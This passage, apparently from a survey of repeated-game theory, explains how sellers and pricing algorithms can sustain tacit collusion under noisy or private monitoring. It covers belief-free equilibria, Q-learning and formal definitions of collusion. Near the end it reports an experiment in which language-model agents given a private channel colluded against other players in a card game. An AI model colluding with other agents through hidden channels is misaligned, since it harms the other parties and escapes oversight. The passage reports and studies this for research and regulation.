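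With the 50 from competitive pricing added, seller 1's return is 68.7 if it ignores the signal and 62.7 if it acts on it, as found earlier, so it does better by ignoring the signal. But if neither seller would punish a bad first week, either could cut its price then at no cost.

A better-designed punishment would not help, because a seller's signal in the first week is about a price it already knows, so its belief is the same after a good signal as after a bad one. The same plan is then best after either signal, and the seller will ignore the signal unless two plans happen to be equally good. If both sellers ignore their first signals, the same argument applies to the second week and every later week. Sellers with independent signals can therefore collude only if they sometimes randomise.

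### Making each seller indifferent

Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way to do this with very simple policies. Each seller randomises in such a way that its rival is always indifferent between its two prices. In the example, both sellers start with High and then follow these rules:

- after charging High and getting a bad signal, switch to Low with probability 0.494;
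- after charging Low and getting a good signal, return to High with probability 0.370;
- otherwise, repeat the last price.

Seller 1's average profit is then 9.2 if seller 2 is now at High and 7.4 if it is at Low. At δ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 92 and 74. The table shows this check for each price seller 1 could charge. The 18 in the last column is the difference between the two totals.

| Seller 2 now charges | Seller 1 charges | Chance that seller 2 then changes its price | Seller 1's discounted total |
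|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.1 × 0.494 = 0.049 | 10 + 0.9 × (92 − 0.049 × 18) = 92 |
| High | Low | 0.6 × 0.494 = 0.296 | 14 + 0.9 × (92 − 0.296 × 18) = 92 |
| Low | High | 0.9 × 0.370 = 0.333 | 2 + 0.9 × (74 + 0.333 × 18) = 74 |
| Low | Low | 0.4 × 0.370 = 0.148 | 5 + 0.9 × (74 + 0.148 × 18) = 74 |

The switching probabilities come from the same comparisons. Against a rival at High, cutting the price gains 4 and makes a bad signal more likely by 0.5, so the rival must switch to Low after a bad signal with a probability p that solves 0.9 × 0.5 × p × 18 = 4. Against a rival at Low, charging High costs 3 and makes a good signal more likely by 0.5, so the rival must return to High after a good signal with a probability q that solves 0.9 × 0.5 × q × 18 = 3.

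Seller 1 no longer has to work out what seller 2 has seen, because both prices are optimal in either case. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call such an equilibrium belief-free, meaning that after every pair of private histories, each player's remaining policy is a best reply to the other's. A seller that saw its rival's records would still have no reason to change its plan. Every belief-free equilibrium is therefore also a sequential equilibrium.

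9.2 is also the upper limit with a public signal when the sellers act alike, because the temptation to cut and the rate of false alarms are the same. The prices differ, however. In the long run both sellers charge High in about 60 per cent of weeks and Low in 17 per cent, and one undercuts the other in the other 23 per cent. An observer would see a lot of undercutting even though both sellers were following the collusive policy exactly. Long-run average profit is about 8.7, lower than 9.2 because the discounted average gives more weight to the early weeks, when both sellers are usually at High.

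These policies require more patient sellers than a public trigger does. They work only if δ is at least 0.82, since at lower values the probability of switching to Low would have to exceed 1. With the public signal, permanent reversion to Low worked for δ of at least 0.656. The signals must also be fairly accurate. If a cut produced a bad signal less than about 49 per cent of the time, a seller would have to be at least as well off facing a rival at Low as one at High, so switching to Low would not punish the rival.

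Each seller's payoff depends only on how its rival starts. If seller 2 starts with High and seller 1 with Low, seller 1 averages 9.2 and seller 2 averages 7.4. The sellers can reach any pair of averages between these two figures by randomising their starting prices. Always charging Low is also belief-free. Ely and Välimäki proved that, with patient players and sufficiently accurate signals, policies of this kind can achieve any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that a folk theorem would allow.

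Ely and colleagues found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria reach only some of the folk-theorem payoffs, even when the noise vanishes. In one of their examples, each player has two actions and the one-period game has a single, inefficient equilibrium. No belief-free equilibrium improves on it, however patient the players are. The two-price example may therefore make collusion look easier than it would be in a market with many possible prices.

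### Objections to exact indifference

An indifferent seller gains nothing by following the rules above. It could charge Low every week and still average 9.2 against a rival who followed them. Economists often defend randomising with an argument John Harsanyi made in 1973. In his argument, a player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only it can see, and these small shocks determine what it does, so it appears to others to randomise. The defence works if the mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in games with ever smaller shocks.

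In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) applied this test under perfect monitoring to the kind of policy that Ely and Välimäki use. They gave each player a small, independent payoff shock in every period. For almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibrium in policies with one period of memory comes close to the original equilibrium.

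Suppose, in the example, that charging High costs a seller one cent more than usual this week. The seller then strictly prefers Low, whatever signal it has just received. Its price would depend on the signal again only if its rival's behaviour made the gain from High depend slightly on the signal too, and short-memory policies are not flexible enough for this to hold for both sellers at once. The result does not cover policies that use the whole history, so it is a stronger objection to the simple rules above than to belief-free equilibrium in general.

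The indifference also depends on the discount factor. The two probabilities are 0.494 and 0.370 at δ = 0.9, but would have to be 0.234 and 0.175 at δ = 0.95. Against a seller who uses the probabilities for 0.9, a rival with a discount factor of 0.89 would charge Low every week, and a rival with 0.91 would charge High every week. The rules therefore do not remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, whereas the permanent trigger policy does under perfect monitoring. *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* shows that with independent private signals, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only playing the one-period equilibrium in every round meets this requirement.

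Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. If there are many separate markets with two sellers each, and nearly all sellers follow the belief-free rules while a few always charge Low, both types average 9.2 against a rule-follower. But against a rival who always charges Low, a seller who does the same earns 5, while a rule-follower averages 3.6. Sellers who always charge Low therefore do slightly better overall, and their numbers will grow if successful policies spread. The belief-free construction shows that collusion is possible with independent signals, but it is a weak basis for predicting that real sellers will collude.

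### Correlated signals and simple automata

Trigger policies work again if the signals are sufficiently correlated. Suppose that when both sellers charge High, both get bad signals in 8 per cent of weeks and each gets one alone in 2 per cent. Each seller still has a false alarm in 10 per cent of weeks, and nothing else changes. But if seller 1 gets a bad signal in the first week, there is now a 0.8 probability that seller 2 got one too. By the same calculation as before, punishing is worth 2.81 to seller 1 and carrying on only 1.22. The threat is credible because a seller who sees a bad signal expects its rival to switch to Low anyway. A general slump in demand could produce this correlation by reducing both sellers' sales at once.

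Another solution, used by Sekiguchi and later by Bhaskar and Obara, is to randomise only at the start. Each player begins with Low, the uncooperative action, with some probability. A bad first signal is then informative, because the rival may have started with Low. These results require very accurate signals.

Iwasaki and colleagues implemented Michihiro Kandori and Ichiro Obara's 2010 test in a program and used it to examine every automaton with up to three modes in a prisoner's dilemma with correlated signals. The equilibria included a new family of policies that they call k-period mutual punishment. Under these policies, a seller starts with High, switches to Low after a bad signal, and returns to High once it has seen k bad signals in a row.

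Under this rule, forgiving a rival for charging Low gets both sellers back to High at the same time. Suppose k = 1 and seller 1 has a false alarm in week 1. It charges Low in week 2, and seller 2 sees the cut. In week 3 both charge Low and both see a bad signal, so in week 4 both return to High. If both followed tit-for-tat, copying whatever the rival last seemed to do, the false alarm would make them take turns undercutting each other until another error happened to stop them.

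With nearly perfect signals, k-period mutual punishment with k = 2 earned more for some parameter values than any other non-random equilibrium of that size, including permanent punishment. But when the two sellers almost always see the same signal, tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium, while k-period mutual punishment is not. The right way to retaliate therefore depends on how the sellers' errors are related, which neither seller can observe directly.

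*How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2015) derives the exact condition for the k = 1 version when signals are nearly perfect and joint errors are more common than single ones. With the example's profits and no noise, the condition is δ ≥ 0.8, because a one-week price war costs 5, which must outweigh a gain of 4. If both signals are right in 98 per cent of weeks and both wrong in 1.6 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.89. If both are right in 95 per cent and both wrong in 3 per cent, no discount factor is high enough.

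The same paper studies two firms that compete in two markets. An exhaustive search of small automata found a more profitable policy, "locally cautioning", under which a firm that seems to have been undercut in both markets retaliates in only one. The firm returns to the high price in both markets after a period of mutual cooperation in the market where it did not retaliate. Cooperating in one market gives the firms a way to restore cooperation in both after a mistake.

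### Longer reviews and communication

Sellers can also make better use of poor signals by collecting them for longer before reacting. Suppose seller 2 reviews seller 1 every two weeks and punishes it only if both weeks' signals are bad. An honest seller fails the review with probability 0.01. Cutting its price in one of the weeks raises this to 0.06, so deterring the cut requires a loss of 4/0.05 = 80 for failing, ignoring discounting within the two weeks. This is ten times the loss of 8 required with weekly reviews. But an honest seller now expects to lose 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 every two weeks instead of every week, so its average weekly profit can rise from 9.2 to 9.6. Cutting in both weeks is also unprofitable, because it gains 8 but adds 0.35 × 80 = 28 to the expected loss.

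A loss of 80 is possible only if the sellers are patient, since even permanent reversion to Low would require δ to be about 0.94. Seller 1 must also not find out how the review is going. If it learned after the first week that seller 2 had seen a good signal, it could no longer fail the review and would cut its price in the second week. When signals are independent, seller 1's own observations contain no information about seller 2's signals, so independence helps here even though it damages trigger policies.

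Hitoshi Matsushima combined long reviews with Ely and Välimäki's two modes. In his policies, as Ely and colleagues describe them, a player cooperates or defects throughout a review, then changes mode with a probability that depends on the signals collected. He chose these probabilities so that the most profitable deviation is to do the opposite of what the mode prescribes for the whole review. A long enough review will almost certainly detect such a deviation, however weak each signal is. Matsushima used this to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals that are far from perfect, including signals too weak for the week-by-week version.

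Much of this would be unnecessary if sellers could talk. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for players who announce their private signals. The announcements are common information, so policies can depend on them alone, as they would on a public signal. Players still need a reason to report honestly. A scheme can provide one by making a seller's report affect its rival's future profits but not its own, so that the seller gains nothing by lying. Sellers can also make announcements at long intervals, each covering many periods, which makes wrongful punishment rare for the same reason as in the two-week review.

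*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) shows that players need to observe little if they can communicate. Its main condition, individual full rank, is the detectability condition from the public-signal folk theorem, applied to the other players' private signals. The example satisfies this condition because the chances of a good and a bad signal are 0.9 and 0.1 after High and 0.4 and 0.6 after Low. Two patient sellers who could exchange reports could therefore get close to 10 each. But these theorems don't cover tacit collusion, and Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski have objected that announcements bring back public information, when private monitoring was studied to see whether cooperation survives without it.

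### The folk theorem for private signals

Whether patient players can cooperate in general with private signals and no communication was, in Kandori's words, one of the "best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, answered that they usually can. His folk theorem, which is for sequential equilibria, has three conditions besides patience:

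- the set of payoffs that the theorem covers has as many dimensions as there are players, so that each player can be rewarded or punished separately;
- each player has enough possible signals;
- the signal probabilities are generic, which rules out only exceptional cases.

The two-seller example fails the second condition, because Sugaya's proof needs at least six possible signals per player when there are two players with two actions each, and the example has only two. Sellers who each distinguish six or more levels of weekly sales could meet the condition. The version Sugaya published in 2022 is for two players and again needs neither communication nor a public randomising device.

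The proof divides the game into long phases. Each player has a generous policy and a harsh one for a phase, and both are optimal at the start of every phase whatever the rival has seen. Within a phase, however, players reason about each other's histories. They first tell each other whether they are being generous or harsh, then play and collect signals for a long time, and finally report what they saw. Since they cannot talk, they send all these messages through their actions. In a market, a seller would have to send each message as a sequence of high and low prices, long enough for its rival to read it despite the noise.

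This proves that an equilibrium exists, but it does not plausibly describe how sellers behave, because two sellers would have to share an elaborate code without having agreed on one. Simple policies such as mutual punishment are more plausible, although they work under narrower conditions.

The theorem also allows a wide range of outcomes. With the example's profits and signals rich enough to satisfy the conditions, patient sellers could average anything from just above 5 each to just below 10 each. Profits could also be unequal, with one seller averaging up to nearly 12.5 while the other gets little more than 5. The theory does not predict which of these outcomes will occur, so it is hard to test against prices alone.

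Patience can offset only a limited amount of noise in sellers' signals. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) use the discount factor, the precision of monitoring and the variability of payoffs in equilibrium to derive an upper bound on the strength of players' incentives. The bound holds whether signals are public or private. It is more useful than a folk theorem for modelling sellers who reprice very often and so learn little in each period.

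The results above all concern games with one state. In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) prove a folk theorem for players who learn about an unknown but fixed state from private signals, as sellers might gradually learn how strong demand is. Katsuhiko Aiba (2014) proves a folk theorem for stochastic games, where the state changes, with private signals that are almost perfect. A general POSG combines a hidden, changing state with signals that may be poor.

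### When less information helps a cartel

Better signals about a rival's past prices make punishment more accurate. Ely and colleagues prove that adding noise to the signals never enlarges the set of payoffs that very patient players can reach in belief-free equilibria. But a seller can also use information to choose the best moment to cheat, so a cartel can do better when its members have less information.

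For example, in the earlier calculation with Rotemberg and Saloner's booms, the sellers could not sustain High in a boom because undercutting gained 12 and put at most 9 of future profit at risk. If neither seller knows whether the week is a boom until prices are set, undercutting gains 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 on average. This is less than the 9 at risk, so the sellers can charge High every week.

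*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* argues that a firm can design a more profitable deviation when it knows more about market conditions or about other firms' actions and results. The effect is clearest when a cartel divides the market so that each firm acts as a monopolist at home and stays out of the others' territory. A firm that doesn't know a rival's current price or sales cannot tell when, or by how much, to undercut that rival in its home market. Several real cartels have taken care to keep members' data from each other.

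Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, found a similar practice in the records of a bidding ring that the authorities had uncovered. When the ring feared defection, it did not tell the designated losers what the winner would bid. A loser who knows the winning bid can take the contract by bidding just below it, whereas one who has to guess may give up much of the profit or still lose. The economists estimate from the ring's bids that randomising the winning bid could have raised profits by about 56 per cent. The ring had an explicit agreement, so the case shows that secrecy is valuable to a cartel but not that sellers would adopt it tacitly.

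Pricing software could control information in the same way. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm that competing firms all use, observes demand or costs and decides what to tell them. To maximise collusive profit, it uses upper censorship, which reveals low states but lumps high ones together. In the boom example, it would hide the weeks in which undercutting is most tempting. Prices are then rigid across the hidden states, and in some states they exceed the monopoly level.

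These results also bear on how courts interpret evidence. MIT News reports that firms investigated for price-fixing sometimes defend themselves by pointing out that they shared little information. Wolitzky responds that colluding firms may not need to share much.

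## Equilibrium concepts for agents that learn without knowing the game

In the equilibria described so far, sellers know the demand, the signals and each other's policies, so they can work out what a price cut would do. A pricing program usually starts without this information and learns from the prices it has charged and the profits that followed. Those records can correct a mistaken belief about the profit from a price it charges often, but not from one it never charges. Several equilibrium concepts allow for such mistakes.

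### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Take the two-seller example with perfect monitoring and δ = 0.9. Suppose both sellers charge High every week and would keep doing so whatever the other did, but each believes that a price cut would make its rival charge Low for ever. Each therefore expects a cut to be worth 59, compared with 100 for staying at High, as calculated earlier. Undercutting every week would actually be worth 140, but neither seller ever cuts its price, so neither discovers that its belief is wrong.

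In a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs about the others' policies. Those beliefs must be correct in every situation that actually occurs, but they can be wrong about situations that never occur.

The two sellers are not in a Nash equilibrium, because the best reply to a rival who always charges High is Low. But we can construct a Nash equilibrium with the same prices by giving each seller the permanent trigger policy that its rival wrongly believes it has. This makes the beliefs true, so High still requires δ ≥ 4/9. With three sellers this construction can fail, because two of them may disagree about how the third would react, and the third can have only one policy.

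Fudenberg and Levine's agents know the game and can be wrong only about each other. Subjective equilibrium, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer developed in papers from 1993 and 1995, also lets agents be wrong about the game. Each agent has its own model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Its policy must be optimal if the model is true, and the model must give the right probabilities for everything the agent observes while following that policy. A seller might believe that its customers are so loyal that a price cut would earn 9 instead of 14. It would then charge High at any δ, even below 4/9, where no Nash equilibrium sustains High. The resulting price is supracompetitive, but it isn't tacit collusion because it depends on a mistake about customers.

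Noise lets sellers correct some mistaken beliefs but not others. In the earlier scheme with a public signal and three-week price wars, wars break out even when nobody cheats, so sellers learn how much profit a war costs them. They do not learn how much a price cut would raise the probability of a bad signal, because nobody cuts. If they think the probability would rise by 0.5 when the true figure is 0.2, they expect a cut to gain them 4 but cost 4.90 in future profit. They therefore have no reason to try one, although the true cost would be only 1.96.

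Kalai and Lehrer also showed that players eventually learn to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs, see all actions, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and start with beliefs that do not rule out anything that will actually happen. The last condition is demanding for two sellers who know nothing about each other's software.

### Models that leave something out

A seller can also be wrong about a price that it tests regularly. Suppose its rival plays tit-for-tat, copying the seller's price from the week before, while the seller assumes that each week's profit depends only on that week's price. The seller mostly charges Low and tests High in one week out of ten, chosen at random. In its records, High earns 2.8 on average and Low earns 5.9, so it stays with Low, even though charging High every week would earn 10 a week.

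The records contain the evidence the seller needs. A typical test costs the seller 3 that week and gains it 9 the next, when the rival copies High and the seller is back at Low. But in the seller's model, that gain comes from playing Low, and more data would not change this.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) defined Berk-Nash equilibrium for agents of this kind. Each agent considers a set of models θ, which may not include the true one. In a one-period version, it settles on the model that minimises

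K(θ) = Σ π(a) Σ P(y | a) ln [P(y | a) / P_θ(y | a)],

where π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, P(y | a) is the true probability that it then observes y, and P_θ(y | a) is the probability under the model. The agent's policy must be optimal under the model it settles on. An action that the agent never takes has no weight in the sum, so the mistakes of the previous section can persist here too. In addition, the chosen model only has to fit better than the agent's other models, and it may fit badly.

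Sellers can also reach high prices when their demand models leave out the rival's price. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 12 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r, and both sellers fit a straight line to their own prices and sales. If they vary their prices independently, each correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 loses 2 sales. Both then settle at 4, the one-period equilibrium, and earn 32 each. But if their prices always change together, for example because a common cost moves both, each estimates that raising its price by 1 loses only 1 sale. Both then settle at 6 and earn 36 each, which maximizes their joint profit. If its rival charged 6, a seller that knew the true demand would charge 4.5 and earn 40.5.

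The independent case has a counterpart in a more realistic market. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study sellers who do not know that they have rivals. In the market that motivates the paper, sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts gradually. Each seller sees only the market price and its own output, and attributes everything else to the market or to chance. Chu and colleagues prove that the sellers' policies nevertheless converge to the Nash equilibrium that fully informed sellers would play.

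Each seller holds its policy fixed for a period while adding small independent variations to its output, then re-estimates its model. Because the variations are independent, the seller correctly estimates its own effect on the price. The model's other coefficients reflect its rivals' behaviour, so the seller chooses roughly the best reply to rivals it does not know about. The proof assumes that such replies always bring the policies closer to equilibrium. Where they do not, prices can keep oscillating. The assumption also implies that the game has only one equilibrium of the type studied, in which output depends linearly on the current price. The theorem therefore does not show that unaware sellers would avoid collusion in a market with several equilibria.

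Convergence is slow. Even in the favourable case, learning has to run about 16 times as long to halve the remaining error. In numerical experiments, firms earned less while learning than in equilibrium, and publishing total output sped up learning considerably. However, publication would also give more sophisticated firms a public signal of each other's conduct, which could help them collude.

### Values instead of beliefs

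Many learning programs have no model of demand or rivals. They store a value for each action in each situation they distinguish, and choose the action with the highest value. Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2012) defined experience-based equilibrium for agents that decide this way. In every situation that keeps recurring, the agent must choose the action with the highest stored value, and that value must equal the average discounted return that actually follows.

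The values an agent assigns to actions it never takes are unrestricted. If a seller and its rival always charge High, the seller correctly values High at 100 but may assign Low any value below 100. This is possible at any discount factor and with signals of any quality, so high prices can persist where noise rules out trigger policies.

| Concept | What must match experience | Mistakes that can persist |
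|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Beliefs about rivals' actions in situations that occur | How rivals would react to something the agent never does |
| Subjective equilibrium | The probabilities of everything the agent observes | Anything about rivals or the game that the agent's own policy never reveals |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | Only as closely as the agent's best model allows | The same, and mistakes about familiar actions if every model is wrong |
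| Experience-based equilibrium | The values of chosen actions in recurring situations | The values of other actions, and of any action in situations that do not recur |

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-studied way to learn such values. The program keeps a table with a row for each thing it can remember, such as last week's prices, and a column for each price it can charge. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging a after memory s and choosing the best prices from then on. Each week has four steps:

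1. The program looks up the row for its current memory s.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes tests another.
3. It observes its profit r and its new memory s′.
4. It changes one entry, replacing Q(s, a) with (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ × (highest entry in row s′)].

The learning rate α determines how far one week's result moves the entry. Suppose both sellers charged High last week, the entry for Low is 80, δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The seller tests Low against a rival who follows the permanent trigger policy, and earns 14. The best entry for its new memory is 50, so the result of the test is 14 + 0.9 × 50 = 59. The entry for Low falls from 80 to 77.9. It would take 29 such tests to bring it within 1 of 59.

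A single agent's value estimates converge to the true values if the rules of its environment do not change, it keeps trying every price in every remembered state, and its learning rate falls suitably. Two learning sellers lack this guarantee because each changes the other's environment as it learns. If they do settle, their prices depend partly on what they remember.

### Resting points with little memory

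If sellers remember nothing, each seller's table has one row. If both keep testing, Low is always better by 3 or 4, and their tables are accurate and stop changing only when both charge Low. But if they stop testing while both charge High, they can stay there, because the entry for High settles at 100 while the entry for Low stays where it was. If the entry for Low was 60, a seller would have to test Low 23 times against a rival charging High before Low looked better.

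Sellers can get stuck at Low in a similar way. The entries are then 50 for Low and 47 for High, and a seller who tests High alone earns 2, which confirms that High is worse. High looks better only after about five weeks in which both sellers test it together, with few weeks in between when only one does. If each seller tests High in 5 per cent of weeks, both test it in the same week once in 400 weeks on average.

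A designer could make escape easier by programming the seller to charge High whenever the entry for High is within 2 of the entry for Low. Escape would then need only two joint tests instead of five. Against a rival that always charges Low, the gap would return to 3, so the seller would not charge High forever. Each designer might therefore choose this bias for its own benefit, without any agreement and without the sellers remembering what their rivals did.

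Now suppose both sellers remember last week's public signal, for example whether the market price was high or low. The signal works as before, and we assume that a bad signal is as likely when both sellers charge Low as when only one does. Always charging Low is still a resting point. From δ = 0.89 upwards, charging High after a good signal and Low after a bad one is also a resting point. At δ = 0.9, a seller who cuts its price gains 4 immediately but loses 4.09 in expected future profit, so the cut is slightly unprofitable.

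A seller who remembers only its own profit may know more or less than this. Without noise, its profit reveals both prices, so it can learn a trigger policy. If profits are noisy, they may reveal only its own price and a private signal. The belief-free rules of the previous section use this information, but they require the seller to be exactly indifferent between prices. A Q-learner chooses the price with the highest estimated value, so a tiny estimation error would make it favour one price instead of mixing randomly as the rules require. Sellers with independent signals cannot collude without that mixing, so once they stop testing, Low is the only resting point at which they are playing best replies.

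### Which memories allow sellers to learn collusion

In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) asks which resting points learning can reach. He studies actor-critic learning, in which a seller stores its policy separately from its value estimates and repeatedly moves the policy a small step towards what the estimates imply is best. The seller also varies its behaviour at random, and the steps shrink over time. In the long run, the policies follow a differential equation in which each seller's policy moves towards the best reply to the other's.

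An equilibrium is stable if policies return to it after a small disturbance. Possnig proves that sellers learn a stable equilibrium with positive probability and never settle at an unstable one. Their policies may instead end up in a cycle. The folk theorem is therefore a poor guide to how learning sellers behave, since they may never reach some of its equilibria and may earn profits that no equilibrium gives.

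He applies this to two firms that choose quantities and see a noisy market price. Both firms have the same memory, which takes one of two values. In the simplest version, it records whether last period's price was low or high. The one-period Nash quantities are then stable whenever they are stable in the one-period game. Under some further conditions on demand and noise, they are also the only symmetric equilibrium.

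In the two-price example, the same kind of memory did allow collusion. After either signal, sellers with this memory face the same problem of weighing this week's profit against the effect on next week's memory. With two prices, High-High and Low-Low can both solve that problem, so the sellers can use one after a good signal and the other after a bad one. The difference is that sellers in Possnig's market cannot switch between two solutions in this way.

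The result changes if a low price switches the memory from A to B or from B to A, while a high price leaves it unchanged. Possnig calls such memories direction-switching. Suppose one firm produces slightly less in A and slightly more in B. A is now more profitable for its rival, which wants to stay in A and leave B. The rival therefore also produces less in A to keep the price high, and more in B to push it down. If its response is bigger than the original change, the two firms move further and further from the Nash quantities.

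This requires the effect on future profits to outweigh the ordinary reaction, which is to produce less when a rival produces more. In a standard market with linear demand and constant unit costs, a firm cuts its output by half a unit when its rival adds one. The effect through the memory must then exceed 1.5 units to make the Nash quantities unstable. In some markets, when firms are patient, there is also a collusive equilibrium with low output in A and high output in B, and firms learn it with positive probability if it is stable. It works much like one-period mutual punishment, because a low price starts the punishment and another low price ends it.

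According to these results, collusion depends partly on the design of the memory and not only on the learning process. A direction-switching memory already contains half of a punishment scheme, and the two firms must share it and start in the same mode. Possnig takes the memory as given, so he does not explain why independent designers would choose it. A regulator could still examine what pricing programs store in memory.

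### High prices after learning stops

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, study ordinary Q-learning by sellers who remember all of last period's prices. The sellers test prices for a fixed time, then always charge the price with the highest entry. In the two-price example, they prove that both sellers will charge High for ever once testing stops if their tables at that point meet two conditions. High must have the highest entry both after the last prices charged during testing and after High-High, and the entry for Low after High-High must be no more than 100.

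The second condition rules out tables that are too optimistic. Suppose that after High-High the entries are 120 for High and 110 for Low. As the sellers keep charging High, the first entry falls towards its true value of 100, and they switch to Low once it drops below 110.

The theorem explains why high prices persist better than it explains how they arise, because it begins with tables that already favour High and does not establish how often learning produces them. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues address how cooperation arises in *Self-play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proving that two copies of the same Q-learner learn to cooperate if their starting values are optimistic enough. Chica and colleagues also criticise the 2023 version of Possnig's work for proving convergence only for the differential equation. His 2024 theorems cover the learning process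 but assume that the sellers' value estimates become accurate.

That assumption separates two explanations for high prices. If the estimates become accurate and the policies settle, the policies are best replies to each other. If testing stops first, prices can stay high simply because sellers have never found out that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues show that both are possible under their conditions. Their sellers may learn the permanent trigger policy, which is an equilibrium in the example when δ ≥ 4/9. They may also learn "naive collusion", in which they charge the high price whatever happened before, but this is an equilibrium only if the high price is already one in the one-period game. Or they may learn to return to the competitive price after a cut and then raise it back in steps.

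All three produce the same price data, with High charged every week. They differ only if someone cuts the price. The table shows the differences for δ = 0.9, where staying at High is worth 100.

| What both sellers have learned | After one seller cuts its price once | Value of that cut |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent trigger policy | Both charge Low for ever | 59 |
| Low for one week, then High again | Both return to High after one week | 99.5 |
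| High whatever happened before | Both stay at High | 104 |

A deviation test can therefore help tell them apart. The researcher forces one seller to cut its price, then records whether the rival retaliates and whether the cut was profitable. Retaliation alone would not show that the policies are best replies to each other, because the rival may be using a row of its table that it rarely visited during learning, and a different cut might still be profitable. Only the full best-reply check for Nash equilibrium would rule out both possibilities.

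Letting the sellers test prices again is less conclusive, because prices would fall in either case. Naive sellers would eventually discover that undercutting is profitable, while a single test would send two sellers following the permanent trigger policy to Low for good. High prices can also persist after learning is complete. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, simulated a market adapted from Green and Porter's and found that Q-learners could learn to collude if they had enough time to complete their learning.

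## Definitions of collusion inside the game

Two learning sellers can end up charging High every week because each would retaliate against a price cut, or because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. Buyers pay the same in both cases. The definition of tacit collusion used so far covers only the sellers who retaliate. Researchers who study AI agents have proposed other definitions, some of which cover both cases.

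### Weak and strong collusion

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion for POSGs in general. Their definition compares what agents earn under two joint policies, the suspect policy π′ and a baseline π. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it using each agent's expected return, Jᵢ. The policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if there is a group of colluders and a group of victims such that:

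- the groups do not overlap, and there are at least two colluders and one victim;
- Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for every colluder i;
- Jᵢ(π′) < Jᵢ(π) for every victim i.

Strong collusion also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria. Neither version mentions intentions, messages or punishments. Agents outside both groups may gain or lose.

The two-seller example needs buyers as a third agent, because without them it has no possible victim. Suppose buyers gain 20 a week if both sellers charge Low, 13 if only one does, and 6 if both charge High. The buyers make no decisions, so the Nash conditions apply only to the sellers.

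With perfect monitoring and δ = 0.9, sellers who always charge Low earn a discounted total of 50 each, and buyers get 200. Under the permanent trigger policy, each seller earns 100 and buyers get 60. The trigger policy is therefore weakly collusive relative to always charging Low. It is also strongly collusive because both joint policies are Nash equilibria. If both sellers charge High whatever happens, the returns are the same as under the trigger policy, but each seller could gain by undercutting the other, so this joint policy is only weakly collusive.

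Requiring the baseline to be an equilibrium keeps some innocent changes from counting as strong collusion. Suppose two of three shops independently learn to forecast demand better and take customers from the third. This is weak collusion relative to their old policies, but not strong collusion, because either of the two could have gained by improving its forecasts alone, so the old policies were not an equilibrium.

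### How the baseline changes the verdict

A repeated game usually has many equilibria, and any of them could serve as the baseline. In the example with a public signal, three-week price wars give each seller an average of 9.02 a week, and the scheme with a shared random draw gives 9.20. Buyers average about 8.7 under the price wars and 8.2 under the random draw.

Both schemes are strongly collusive relative to always charging Low. The random draw is also strongly collusive relative to the price wars, because sellers earn more and buyers get less under it. The price wars also keep prices high by threatening retaliation, but they are not collusive relative to the random draw. An authority that used last year's market as its baseline could therefore clear sellers who colluded in both years.

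An experiment can use its control condition as the baseline. Zeng and Rudzicz did this in a bluffing card game played by four language models, two of which could obtain a private channel. With the channel, the pair's average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game, while the other players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. The other players count as victims even though they lost less than one point on average, because the definition sets no minimum loss. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion, because language models need not play equilibria and checking whether they do would require a separate analysis.

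### Changing the game to prevent collusion

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Foxabbott and colleagues also studied how to prevent collusion by changing parts of a POSG, such as the agents' actions, observations or rewards. They report theoretical and experimental evidence that three such changes work, but *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that they tested these interventions only in toy games.

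The two-seller example shows what changing each part of the game could achieve.

- **Actions.** Suppose sellers must keep each price for eight weeks. A weekly discount factor of 0.9 then becomes 0.43 from one pricing decision to the next, just below the 4/9 that the trigger policy needs.
- **Observations.** Suppose sellers see only the noisy public signal instead of each other's prices. The permanent trigger policy then needs δ ≥ 0.656, so at δ = 0.6 it stops being an equilibrium.
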